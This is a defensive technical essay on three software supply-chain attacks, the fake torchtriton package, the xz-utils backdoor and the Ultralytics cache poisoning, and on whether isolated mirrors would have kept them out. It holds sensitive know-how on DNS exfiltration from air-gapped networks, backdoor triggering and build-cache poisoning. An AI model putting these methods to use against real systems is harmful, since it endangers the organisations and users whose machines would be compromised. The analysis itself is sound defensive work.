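The uploader claimed to be a researcher looking for dependency confusion. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* quotes a statement in which the uploader denied intending to steal secrets and claimed to have told Facebook on 29 December and filed bug-bounty reports with affected companies. Wiz (2022) adds that the uploader reported deleting the data. PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 pm GMT on 30 December. If the uploader did tell Facebook the day before, the delay may have occurred because Facebook's parent company,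 Meta, had handed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation only a few months earlier.

The package's page on PyPI carried a notice that this was "not the real torchtriton package". One participant advised against trusting it in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum. Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos also rejected the idea that it was a false alarm, because the program deliberately took people's files. A proof of concept would have had little need for their private keys. The motive makes little difference to the operator of a mirror, and the notice wouldn't have helped, because pip doesn't show package descriptions during installation.

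### Two mirrors in the last week of December

Suppose that the operators of two isolated networks want the nightly build of 27 December.

The first operator treats PyPI and PyTorch's index as one pool. The staging machine runs pip with both indexes configured, and pip copies the false package onto the disk because its version, 3.0.0, is higher than the real one's, 2.0.0 plus a label. If the operator instead uses a mirroring tool that copies both packages, they sit in the internal mirror under one name, and pip picks the false one when a researcher inside installs the nightly build.

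The second operator binds each package name to a single source, so torchtriton can come only from PyTorch's index, and the staging machine never queries PyPI for it. The fake package's version number and how long it stayed on PyPI therefore make no difference.

| Network | Source of torchtriton | Copy installed | Could the stolen files have left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | Both indexes pooled | False | Yes |
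| Connected | Bound to PyTorch's index | Genuine | Nothing stolen |
| Isolated | Both indexes pooled | False | Only if DNS queries reach the outside |
| Isolated | Bound to PyTorch's index | Genuine | Nothing stolen |

The air gap changes nothing in the third column. An ordinary laptop with the binding would have received the genuine package, and an isolated cluster without it would have received the false one. (A hold period longer than the five days of exposure would also have kept the false package out.)

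PyTorch deleted every nightly package that depended on torchtriton, and a dummy package replaced the fake one on PyPI, but copies that people had already stored remained. In a January 2023 forum thread, *PyTorch2.0 dev20230105 crashes kernel in jupyternotebook when starting training*, a user with internet access reported going back to the 26 December build. The user was told that those files were no longer on the server, so they must have come from the user's cache, and that reinstalling them might bring back the malware. A mirror that adds new files but never deletes old ones would also have kept the fake package.

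Comparing hashes would have helped only an operator who had recorded the genuine package's hash before the false package appeared. Stufft objects that hash checking moves the problem to whatever system generates the hashes. A script that updated the approved hashes on 27 December, with both indexes configured, would have recorded the false package's hash.

### Writing the binding

The simplest way to bind a package to an index is to use one index at a time. According to its listing, PyTorch's index also carries common dependencies such as numpy and requests, so a staging machine can often fetch a nightly build from there without consulting PyPI. The user with the January crash had reinstalled the nightly build this way.

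An operator who needs many packages from both places can write a map from names to sources. Stufft reproduces one such proposal, in which every name beginning with "torch" comes from PyTorch and everything else comes from PyPI. That map would have fetched the genuine torchtriton in December, but it would have failed after the repair, because pytorch-triton begins with "py" and falls under the second rule. The staging machine would have fetched PyTorch's dummy, which is harmless but useless. If a stranger had registered the new name first, the machine would have fetched the stranger's copy, with no genuine version to compete with it. It is safer to list each name individually and reject any name not on the list, although an import will then fail whenever a project adds a dependency.

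Ranking the indexes is less work. The installer uv searches them in order and stops at the first one that has the package, according to uv's *PIP COMPATIBILITY*. With PyTorch's index first, uv would have installed the genuine torchtriton. It would also have taken numpy and requests from PyTorch's index, and Sarahan warns that such an installer uses an older version from the preferred index even when a newer one exists elsewhere. The operator could therefore miss a security fix for requests without seeing an error message. Stufft objects that ranking fails silently, because if the preferred index later acquires an unrelated package under a familiar name, the installer takes that one.

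### DNS queries that leave an isolated network

On the pooled mirror's network, the malware would have run for any researcher who installed the nightly build on Linux and imported triton. It could have sent stolen data out only if DNS queries could leave the network.

Ducklin explains in *PyTorch* that the binary packed the stolen data into what looked like server names under a domain that the uploader controlled. Looking up such a name delivers the data to the domain's owner, as it did with SUNBURST's first reports. Unlike SUNBURST, which then needed a reply with orders, this binary needed no reply, so a network that let the lookups out but blocked every answer would still have lost the files.

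An internal DNS resolver sends nothing outside if it knows only internal names and rejects all others. But a laboratory's resolver might forward unfamiliar names to the site's resolver, which forwards them to the company's, which is on the internet. Although each administrator's configuration is sensible on its own, together they let DNS queries leave a network that has no web access, email or route for ordinary traffic.

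PyTorch says that the queries used a particular outside DNS server. The binary may have contacted that server directly or through the machine's usual resolver. A firewall that lets only the official resolver send queries outside would have stopped direct queries, but it would have let the data through if the resolver passed the queries on, so an operator has to plan for that possibility.

A failed lookup of an outside name from inside the network doesn't prove that the network is safe, since the query may have left and only the answer failed to return. A better test is to look up a unique name under a domain the tester owns and check whether the query reached that domain's DNS server.

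Monitoring for unusual DNS volume would catch some thefts. A DNS name is limited to 253 characters, so each query carries fewer than 200 bytes of stolen data. A file close to the size limit would need over 500 queries if compression did not shrink it, and a full home directory could need hundreds of thousands. But an SSH private key is rarely larger than a few kilobytes and fits into about twenty queries, which could easily go unnoticed on a busy machine.

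If nothing forwards the DNS queries out of the network, the data stays inside it, though perhaps not only on the machine it came from. PyTorch calls the queries encrypted, but Ducklin considers them obfuscated, because the key is in the binary and anyone with the binary and the queries can recover the files. An internal resolver that logs every lookup would therefore have stored a recoverable copy of the researcher's private keys, and staff might later have taken the log, with the keys in it, outside the network.

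Downloading the fake package to the staging machine would not have run the binary, but importing triton there, even for a quick test, would have run it and sent out the machine's keys.

### Clusters that use only stable releases

PyTorch's stable packages were not affected because they did not depend on torchtriton. A cluster that installed only stable releases would not have fetched the fake package as a dependency, even through a pooled mirror. If the cluster's operator had copied all of PyPI that week, the mirror would have contained the file, but it would have done nothing until someone requested it by name.

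A rule against nightly builds is therefore a reasonable precaution, but it would have worked here only because the unclaimed name belonged to a nightly dependency. pip compares versions the same way for stable software. Any organisation that keeps private packages on its own index, and lets pip consult PyPI as well, is exposed if a stranger can register one of those names on PyPI. According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security company Tenable found that an attacker could have used dependency confusion to replace an internal package that Google preinstalled in Cloud Composer, its tool for managing data pipelines. Frontier model developers are likely to have many private packages, and some will also want nightly builds, for new hardware or for features that won't reach a stable release for months.

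Placeholders like PyTorch's are the usual defence, and Nvidia uses them for its CUDA packages, according to the forum thread on the incident. They protect only the names an organisation remembers to register. They also make the names of its internal packages public, which the owner of a secret network may not want.

### pip's handling of several indexes since 2022

In May 2026, pip's documentation still described the same default, in which pip searches every index without priority and installs the best version it finds. The documentation warns that adding an extra index to find private packages is unsafe because it allows dependency confusion. NVD's *CVE-2018-20225*, the official US record of the behaviour, is marked "disputed" because one side of a long argument among pip's developers and users holds that pip works as designed.

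Stufft's proposal would have changed the default by having repositories publish statements about which of their packages belonged together. He recommended that installers stop with an error when a name appeared in two repositories without such a statement. Python's packaging community accepted the proposal provisionally, on the condition that PyPI, at least one other repository and pip all implemented it. They never all did, and the proposal was rejected in 2026, after three years.

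Sarahan's proposal, still a draft in July 2026, only names the two behaviours, "version priority" for pip's and "index priority" for uv's, without proposing that any installer switch. *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion (#8606)* (Ashutosh0x, 2026) offers code that would let users tell pip to stop at the first index with a match. The request was still open in February 2026, and a pip maintainer had warned that volunteers review such changes slowly. Neither proposal would change pip's default of choosing the highest version from all indexes.

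## The xz-utils backdoor, 2024

The xz-utils backdoor came from one of the project's maintainers, who was entitled to publish its releases. By contrast, the Orion attackers had to break into SolarWinds, and the person who uploaded the false torchtriton had no role in PyTorch.

XZ Utils compresses and unpacks files in the .xz format. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora use the format for software archives and kernel images, and other programs use the format through the project's library, liblzma. In February and March 2024, a maintainer known only as Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could let its makers take control of a machine through the SSH server, which accepts remote logins.

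### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates Jia Tan's first message to the project's mailing list to 29 October 2021. The message contained a harmless patch, and Jia Tan then sent more patches that look fine in hindsight.

In April 2022 other people began to complain. Someone called Jigar Kumar objected that a patch from Jia Tan was being ignored, although Collin had already accepted four. Someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised, mentioned long-term mental health problems, and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". They kept pressing him to hand the project over. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Cox thinks the complainers were probably invented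 to put pressure on Collin, because many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the source code without asking anyone. Cox dates the first release that Jia Tan built to March 2023, but *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates it to December 2022. Either way, at least eleven months of ordinary maintenance followed before the attack. Przymus and Durieux found from the project's records that Jia Tan had contributed more documentation and translation than code. Jia Tan also announced releases, answered bug reports, and moved the repository and then the website to GitHub, the code-hosting service, which gave Jia Tan's account control of both.

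Only eight of Jia Tan's commits (recorded changes to the source) were malicious. Przymus and Durieux doubt that anyone could have distinguished the others from a keen volunteer's work, and a mirror operator who judged suppliers by their record would have rated Jia Tan highly. The method may also have been tried elsewhere. Openwall (2024) noted that the OpenJS and OpenSSF foundations, which support open-source projects, published an alert on 15 April 2024 about a credible but failed takeover attempt.

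### Two releases and a slow login

Jia Tan added the hidden payload to the repository on 23 February 2024, according to Cox, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. Within days, Jia Tan was emailing a Fedora developer to get the new version into Fedora 40.

Przymus and Durieux believe the attacker timed the release for upcoming Red Hat and Debian versions. Cox relays a suggestion from the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that the attacker was in a hurry. Developers of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, were planning to stop one of its libraries from loading liblzma, which would have defeated the attack. They mentioned the idea in January and made the change on 5 March. Both explanations could be true.

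Faults in the backdoor showed up on 4 March, when Valgrind, a tool that checks for memory errors, began reporting them on Red Hat's distributions at exactly the point where the malicious code started. Jia Tan published a decoy fix on 8 March, then published the real one on 9 March by replacing the files that held the payload. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, had also noticed the Valgrind errors, and he saw that SSH logins on Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time. A rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, according to his report, which Patrakov (2024) quoted in full in a reply on the same mailing list. Freund traced the delay to liblzma and at first suspected Debian's package, but then found the backdoor in the original project's releases. He warned Debian and other distributors privately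 on 28 March and disclosed the backdoor publicly on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

By then several distributions had shipped an affected version, but the backdoor could work only where the SSH server loaded liblzma. The table draws on Cox and on Malka's *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025).

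| Distribution | What it had shipped | Did its SSH server load liblzma? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable, where new versions arrive first | 5.6.0 from 26 February, 5.6.1 from 27 March | Yes |
| Debian testing, which becomes the next stable release | 5.6.0 from 5 March | Yes |
| Fedora 40 beta and Rawhide, Fedora's development version | A backdoored version | Yes |
| Arch Linux | 5.6.1 | No |
| Gentoo | 5.6.0 | No |
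| NixOS | A backdoored version | No |

openSUSE also distributed the malicious packages, according to Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025), and Linux Compatible lists a security update from Kali, a distribution for security testers. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

### From a test file to the SSH server

The payload was compiled code disguised as test data. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files to test its decoder, and the project's notes had long explained that many of these files had no more readable source because people made them by hand. Jia Tan added two such files with the payload scrambled inside them. Freund pointed out that none of the tests in 5.6.0 used them.

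The instructions for unpacking the payload were in the release archives, not the repository. Release archives for C projects often include generated build files that are not in the repository, so that users don't have to install the tools that make them. Jia Tan's archives included an altered copy of one common build file. When someone built XZ Utils from the archive, this file started a chain of scripts that decoded the test data and linked the payload into liblzma. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's account, confirms that the repository never contained the trigger and that the test files are harmless without it.

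The scripts continued only if the build was for Linux on 64-bit Intel-type processors, used the GNU compiler and linker, and was producing a package in Debian's format or in RPM, the format that Fedora and Red Hat use. Because of the packaging condition, anyone who compiled the archive by hand would have got a clean library. Freund thought the condition was probably there to hinder investigators.

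OpenSSH, the usual SSH server, does not depend on liblzma, a compression library. But Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to notify systemd when it is ready, and the systemd library they used for this loaded liblzma into the SSH server, which authenticates logins.

The payload took control through a feature called ifunc, which lets a library run a small function while a program is starting, normally to pick the fastest version of a routine for the processor. An account called Hans Jansen had contributed the code that used ifunc in XZ Utils in June 2023. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether that was part of the plan. Cox is more suspicious, because Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt 5.6.1 and has no other presence online.

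At that early moment, a program's table of addresses for library functions is still writable. The payload waited for the system to look up the function that checks RSA signatures during a login, and substituted the address of its own function. The system then locked the table as usual, with the false address in it.

From then on, the SSH server passed keys from connecting machines to the attacker's function. According to a preliminary analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, included in Patrakov's message, the function looked for a command hidden in each key, decrypted it, and checked its signature against one fixed public key. If the signature was valid, the server ran the command before anyone had logged in. Otherwise the login continued as usual. The signature also covered the server's own identifying key, so nobody could record a command sent to one machine and replay it against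 another.

Only the holder of the matching private key could use the backdoor. Affected servers responded normally to everyone else, so Valsorda saw no reliable way to scan a network for them. Przymus and Durieux also describe a way for the attacker to log in with any password, but Valsorda ruled this out in an early analysis.

### Which mirrors would have held it

The backdoor never reached Debian stable, so an air-gapped mirror of that release would not have contained it. When Debian's developers worried that their own build machines might be compromised, they rebuilt them with the stable release. An internet-connected server running Debian stable was also free of the backdoor, so the air gap would have made no difference.

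A mirror of Debian testing would have copied the malicious package in any snapshot between 5 March and the rollback on 28 March, unless the operator held back new versions for longer than that period. An isolated site may have good reason to mirror a development branch, for example if the stable release does not yet support its hardware. Some sites also import container images, which bundle a program with most of an operating system, and a researcher who imports one may not know which branch of Debian it came from.

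The backdoor had not yet reached the stable branches. Fedora 40 was already in beta with the backdoor in it, and on 28 March, the day Freund raised the alarm, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take version 5.6.1 from Debian. If Freund had not raised the alarm, finished releases would probably have included the backdoor within months, and a mirror restricted to stable software would then have imported it with every signature valid.

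The staging machine is a separate case because it is on the internet. If it had run Debian testing and accepted SSH connections from outside, whoever held the key could have taken it over directly and then altered any software waiting for transfer.

### A backdoor that waits for a connection

Most Linux machines in a computing cluster run an SSH server so that people and scripts can reach them. On a machine with the affected Debian or Fedora packages, the backdoor would have installed its hook when that server started, after checking its surroundings again. Freund found that it stayed inactive if the program had the wrong name or location, if someone had launched it from a terminal, or if certain debugging settings were on. None of the checks he found concerned the network, so an isolated server would have run the code just as a connected one did.

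To use the xz backdoor, the attackers had to connect to the compromised server themselves. They could not have done so on an isolated network, since they had no route into it. They could not even have found out that a copy was there, because the backdoor, unlike SUNBURST and the torchtriton binary, did not contact its makers.

Blocking incoming SSH at a firewall would have protected a connected server from outsiders as well as an air gap does. Akamai's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes servers that accepted SSH from the internet as the machines at risk. Blocking outgoing connections, which CISA told Senator Wyden would have neutralised SUNBURST, would not have protected those servers.

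An air gap gives no protection against attacks from inside the isolated network. Clusters usually allow SSH between their machines because staff and software depend on it. Anyone inside who held the private key could have run commands on every affected server without an account. An insider working for the attackers could have done this, and so could malware that had arrived in another package. The key might not have had to enter the network. Each signature was tied to one server, so the key's holder could presumably have signed a command elsewhere for somebody to carry in.

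That would also have required the people behind Jia Tan to have an agent or a foothold in the same network that had imported their package, which is unlikely for most organisations. It is less unlikely for a network whose owner expects to be a target of intelligence services, which recruit insiders and can wait. Akamai points out that operations this long are usually the work of states, though nobody has established who Jia Tan was.

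The backdoor opened no route to the outside, so the intruder would also have needed another way to get stolen data out. It would have been more useful for sabotage, or for moving from an unimportant machine to one that held something valuable. Defenders might have noticed the intrusion, because the backdoor ran commands directly from the SSH server process, whereas in a normal login the server starts a shell for the user and commands run from there. Akamai suggests monitoring for that difference.

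### What review could have caught

The usual integrity checks would have passed, because Jia Tan signed the archives with a key that the project's users had reason to trust, and the published hashes were correct.

Reading the repository would probably not have exposed the backdoor either. The reviewer would have seen two new binary files among many others in the same folder, with a plausible explanation attached and no code that unpacked them. Another visible clue appeared in late February, when Jia Tan introduced a small typing error into a test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The error made the test always fail, so the xz program was built without that protection. A careful reader might have caught the error, but it would have looked like an accidental mistake.

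Comparing the release archive with the repository would have turned up the altered build file, along with many innocent differences. Malka reports that someone proposed such a check for NixOS, but argues that it doesn't work in practice because archives so often differ for good reasons. Farmer adds in a university lecture, *The XZ Utils Backdoor*, that people rarely examine build scripts they take to be machine-generated. Comparing each generated file with its usual version would have been much more useful, because the altered file was a modified copy of a standard one that many projects share. Malka's listing of the differences runs to about thirty lines, so a reviewer would have had very little to read, although the new lines had comments that made them look routine.

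Rebuilding helps only if it starts from the right source. An operator who rebuilt the Debian package from Jia Tan's archive would have met all the script's conditions and produced the backdoor again, even on a clean machine. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out that reproducible builds, which give identical results every time, also reproduce any compromise in the archive. A build from the repository would have been clean. Arch Linux switched to the repository on 28 March, and Debian's packaging tools already supported building from one.

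Malka, a NixOS developer, was surprised to find that his distribution had used Jia Tan's archive, since its packagers generally prefer the copies that GitHub generates automatically from a repository. They could not use such a copy for XZ Utils because of a circular dependency. Building XZ Utils from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, and NixOS needs XZ Utils before it can build autoconf.

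Malka proposes building XZ Utils a second time, from the repository, once the other tools exist. If the two results differ, something in the archive has changed the program. The comparison avoids most false alarms because it ignores differences that don't affect the finished library. However, it works only if the malicious script acts during one of the builds. Jia Tan's script acted only during a Debian or RPM package build, so an operator would have had to run both builds as package builds of that kind. Otherwise both results would have been clean, and they would have matched.

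A provenance requirement could have achieved something similar with less work. It would have admitted only archives built automatically from the repository, which would have excluded the ones Jia Tan made by hand. Jia Tan could have responded by putting the build file into the repository, but another contributor might have read it there.

Other proposals are meant to limit the damage without detecting the malicious code. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that separates the phases of a build. The phase that compiles liblzma does not need the test files, and without access to them the script would have had no payload to insert.

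Automated testing of new releases has improved, but it is poorly suited to catching this backdoor. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs a new version of a program on generated inputs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm if an input makes the program use the operating system in a way that is unusual for the new version and not seen in the old one. In trials on 13 open-source projects, Lily detected 83% of backdoored releases on average and wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe ones. At that rate, an operator importing a thousand safe updates would have to investigate about 43 false alarms.

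Kokkonis and colleagues name three earlier attacks that Lily would probably have prevented. They cite the xz attack as an example of the problem but do not include it among the three. They may have left it out because the backdoor did nothing unusual for a visitor without a valid signature, and no amount of random input will produce one.

A trial run of the update could have exposed the backdoor, because it slowed down the SSH server. On Freund's machine, the server took about half a second to print its help text when the backdoor was active, and a hundredth of a second when it was inactive. An operator who timed services before and after every update would have seen the delay if systemd had started the server. Very few people measure this, and even fewer would suspect a compression library of causing the delay.

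### Infected images in a public registry

Debian withdrew the package within a day of Freund's private warning, but copies survived inside container images. In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, the largest public collection of such images, still contained the backdoor. Most carried the date 11 March 2024 in their names. Binarly also found the backdoor in 24 other images that people had built on top of these. Eight were versions of an image for OpenCV, a computer-vision library, and another was for running automated build jobs. Four of the 24 were the newest version their publishers offered.

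Binarly counts "more than 35" affected images in total. It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* reports 35 in addition to the original 12, which seems to be a misreading. The real number may well be higher, because Binarly checked only a hand-picked list from Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories, looked only at images based on Debian, and did not search for images built on the 24. Binarly sells tools for finding such code, but it published the identifiers of the affected images, so anyone can check the claim.

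Binarly asked Debian (2025) to remove ten of the images. Debian's cloud team (2025) replied that it did not maintain them and referred Binarly to the people who did, who decided to leave the images in place. It's FOSS quotes one of these maintainers, Tianon Gravi, who cited the "wafer thin vectors of attack", the age of the images, and their status as development versions that nobody should have used in production. Binarly agreed that an attacker would need the private key and a network connection to a container running an SSH server, which containers often don't do, but still considered it wrong to keep offering a known backdoor to the public.

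The age of these images makes them harder for an isolated network to exclude. Researchers often use an image from an exact date so that they can repeat an experiment, and an image from March 2024 would satisfy any hold period. It would also pass a check that the publisher still offers it. The operator would have to search the image for the affected library, which is easy now that the backdoor is known. Binarly released a free scanner for the backdoor within a day of the disclosure.

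## The Ultralytics releases on PyPI, 2024

The company Ultralytics publishes a Python library, also called ultralytics, that runs the YOLO family of models for finding and classifying objects in images. In December 2024, outsiders got four malicious versions of the library onto PyPI within three days. They first tampered with the project's automated build pipeline, which then published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Two days later they uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 themselves with a stolen PyPI token, a credential that lets a program publish packages.

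The library had almost 60 million downloads at the time, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Some people had it only because other software installed it. The developers of ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, said in a statement that their program did not need ultralytics but some very popular add-ons did, so anyone who newly installed one of those add-ons that week might have received a malicious version.

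### A branch name that ran as a command

Ultralytics builds its releases on GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows. Some workflows start whenever an outsider proposes a change to the code, called a pull request. One of Ultralytics' workflows copied the name of the outsider's branch, the line of development that holds the proposed change, directly into a command. On 4 December, an account called openimbot opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained commands, and the machine running the workflow ran those commands.

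Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) identifies the workflow as format.yml and its trigger as pull_request_target. That trigger is risky because it gives a job the project's own token, secrets and cache access even when an outsider started it (GitHub, 2026). An early account, Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, attributes the attack to a different workflow with the ordinary pull_request trigger. Snyk's version is more likely, because the ordinary trigger doesn't give secrets to jobs started by outsiders.

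The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported a weakness of the same type in Ultralytics in August 2024. According to Snyk's timeline, the company fixed it the same day and reintroduced it ten days later.

The attackers deleted their files afterwards, but GitGuardian, which scans public GitHub activity for leaked passwords, had kept a copy of the first script. The script searched the build machine's memory for the credentials to the project's build cache and sent them to the attackers. GitGuardian dates the first pull request's activity to between 19:57 and 20:32, while Snyk reports that the two requests opened at 19:33 and 19:57. In both timelines, the theft came before version 8.3.41 appeared at 20:51.

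### Cache poisoning

Building a package requires other packages, and a build cache stores them between runs because downloading them every time is slow. Each cache entry has a key, and a later job that uses the same key gets the stored files instead of new downloads. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, a job that finds no match on its own branch searches the default branch, the project's main line, next, so an entry stored there can reach many jobs.

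Cache poisoning means putting altered files into that store. The attacker needs to control only one job that can write to the cache, even a trivial one that can't publish anything. A more privileged job, such as the one that builds releases, later restores the altered files and runs them. The source code and build instructions don't change, so reviewers can't detect the attack by reading them.

According to Snyk, the poisoned cache entries at Ultralytics were Python packages that pip had stored. When the release job used them, the attackers' code changed two files in the finished package. SUNSPOT had done much the same to Orion, but this attack took an evening and used a published technique. Khan's *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) had described the technique seven months earlier, and the script GitGuardian recovered was a copy of Khan's demonstration.

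It is less clear who started the release. Ultralytics' automation account triggered it at 20:50, and Khan inferred that the attackers held a credential for that account. But GitGuardian found that the attackers made no direct use of their write access to the repository. They may simply have poisoned the cache and waited for the next release.

Attackers poisoned a build cache again in 2026 to publish malicious versions of TanStack's JavaScript libraries. In June 2026 GitHub removed write access to the default branch's cache from jobs that outsiders can trigger (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would have blocked the route through openimbot's pull requests, but it probably doesn't block a malicious dependency that runs inside a trusted job, which Khan had also warned about. Many packages share this kind of pipeline. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions security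 in Python packages*, counted about 56,000 repositories whose workflows refer to the same standard tool for publishing to PyPI.

### Four versions in three days

The times below come from Snyk. For the first two versions, they match PyPI's internal audit log, as reproduced in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024).

| Version | Published (UTC) | Removed (UTC) | Time available | Route to PyPI |
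|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Project's own pipeline |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 | 1 h | Project's own pipeline |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Direct upload with a token |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Direct upload with a token |

Ultralytics released version 8.3.42 to fix 8.3.41, but the maintainers had not yet found the cause, and the same pipeline put the same malicious code into the new version. Administrators of an isolated network who delay new versions but make exceptions for security fixes might have kept out 8.3.41 and then quickly approved 8.3.42.

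Sources disagree about whether 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, which the project released between the two attacks, were affected. *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists them as affected. Snyk's advisory *Malicious Embedded Code Affecting ultralytics package* leaves them out, and ReversingLabs calls 8.3.43 clean. The OSV list is probably too broad, because it covers everything from 8.3.41 up to the fix in 8.3.47. An operator who used it to block packages would have lost two harmless versions. Wiz's statement that versions after 8.3.42 were safe was more dangerous, because it stopped being true once the compromised 8.3.45 appeared.

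### How users and Google Colab noticed

Mining cryptocurrency uses a lot of processor time. Google Colab, which rents out machines for running Python, automatically checks for such abuse and began blocking users who had only run YOLO. One of them complained publicly at 23:46 on 4 December, less than three hours after the release of 8.3.41. At 05:34 the next morning, a user called metrizable reported that the package on PyPI contained code missing from the GitHub repository. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* says that metrizable found this by comparing the two. A report from users of a ComfyUI add-on followed a minute later, so Wiz seems wrong to credit ComfyUI with the first alert.

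Version 8.3.41 remained on PyPI for almost four hours after metrizable's report. During the second attack, Khan announced at 04:00 on 7 December that both new versions were malicious, but they remained available for another six hours.

The miner's heavy processor use shortened the exposure window, and a less noticeable payload might have stayed on PyPI longer. Comparing the package with the repository would have exposed that payload too, but only if someone had thought to do it.

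### What the attestations showed

Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives a project's workflow a short-lived credential for each release, so nobody has to store a permanent one. Its releases also carried provenance attestations. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* describes how the valid attestations on versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 helped the investigators. The attestations proved that both releases had come through the project's own workflow, so the malicious code had entered either through the repository or during the build. Because the repository was clean, the investigators suspected the build and then its cache.

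Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository. Somebody had uploaded them with an ordinary PyPI token. According to PyPI, the token may have been left over from before Ultralytics adopted Trusted Publishing. It was still valid and available to the project's workflows, so anyone who broke into the workflows could steal it. The security company HiddenLayer said the attackers might instead have taken over the chief executive's PyPI account, but the leftover token explanation requires fewer assumptions.

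Attackers have continued to target stored tokens. In September 2025, PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reported that attackers had altered many projects' workflows to send out these tokens. PyPI cancelled the affected tokens, apparently before anyone had used them to publish.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build PyPI's attestations, disputed this in remarks that Gooding quotes. He said the workflow had produced correct attestations and PyPI had verified them. The attestations accurately recorded where the package was built, but the build itself had been compromised.

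An operator who required a matching attestation for ultralytics would have rejected the two later versions and accepted the two earlier ones. Few operators could have made this a general rule, because only 9% of the 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations for their latest release that month.

### The payloads

Three of the four versions contained a downloader, a short piece of code that fetches the real payload from the internet and starts it. The fourth, 8.3.45, stole information. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) prints the code of each version, which shows that none contained a miner, although some accounts describe all four as miners.

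In versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the downloader ran when a program created a YOLO model. It checked the operating system and processor type, fetched a Linux or macOS version of XMRig, a common mining program, and deleted the file once the miner had started. The miner then connected to a server to earn Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency.

Version 8.3.45 acted earlier, as soon as a program imported the library. It sent the machine's environment variables and a list of the files in the current directory to webhook.site, a public service for receiving test messages. The first message from a Linux machine arrived at 01:42:36, less than a minute after publication. Within another 43 seconds the service had recorded 100 messages, its limit for free users. Each machine sent two messages, so Schulz and colleagues count 50 machines, of which 44 were running jobs on GitHub Actions. Automated jobs are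 good targets because they often install the newest version of everything and often hold credentials. Version 8.3.46 no longer stole data and instead downloaded a miner for Linux.

### Would an isolated network have let it in, and run it?

A snapshot import would have copied any malicious version on PyPI when it ran. A nightly copy at 03:00 UTC would have collected 8.3.41 on 5 December and the last two malicious versions on 7 December. A daily copy at noon would have missed all four. A one-day hold would also have excluded them, since each was available for less than thirteen hours.

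The malicious code would have been easier to catch in review than the code in Orion or xz-utils. It was readable Python, and ReversingLabs shows that a comparison with version 8.3.40 points directly to the two altered files. Rebuilding the first two versions from the repository would have removed the malicious code, provided the operator did not use Ultralytics' cache. The other two versions had no matching release to rebuild.

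Inside the network, the code would have run for anyone who used the library on an ordinary Linux machine. The downloader would then have tried to download a file from the internet and failed. The published code in 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 doesn't check for a failed download before preparing the file for use, so the researcher's program would probably have stopped with an error. That error would have been a warning, but the researcher could easily have mistaken it for a routine failure to download model weights. In 8.3.46 the download ran in the background, so the program would have kept running.

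The theft in 8.3.45 would also have failed, even if the resolver had let DNS queries out. The code sent the data over an ordinary web connection, whereas the torchtriton binary needed only DNS queries.

A firewall is less certain to have stopped the miners. Version 8.3.46 fetched its miner from XMRig's page on GitHub, which many organisations let their researchers reach. In those organisations, the firewall would have had to block the miner's connection to the mining server. As with torchtriton, testing the package on the staging machine would have been risky, because importing 8.3.45 there would have sent out that machine's environment variables.

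### What the attackers did not attempt

Woodruff called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attackers had only added a miner. The attackers could change any file in the package during the first attack and upload their own package in the second, so they could have put the payload in the package instead of leaving it on the internet. The fake torchtriton package had contained its malicious program two years earlier.

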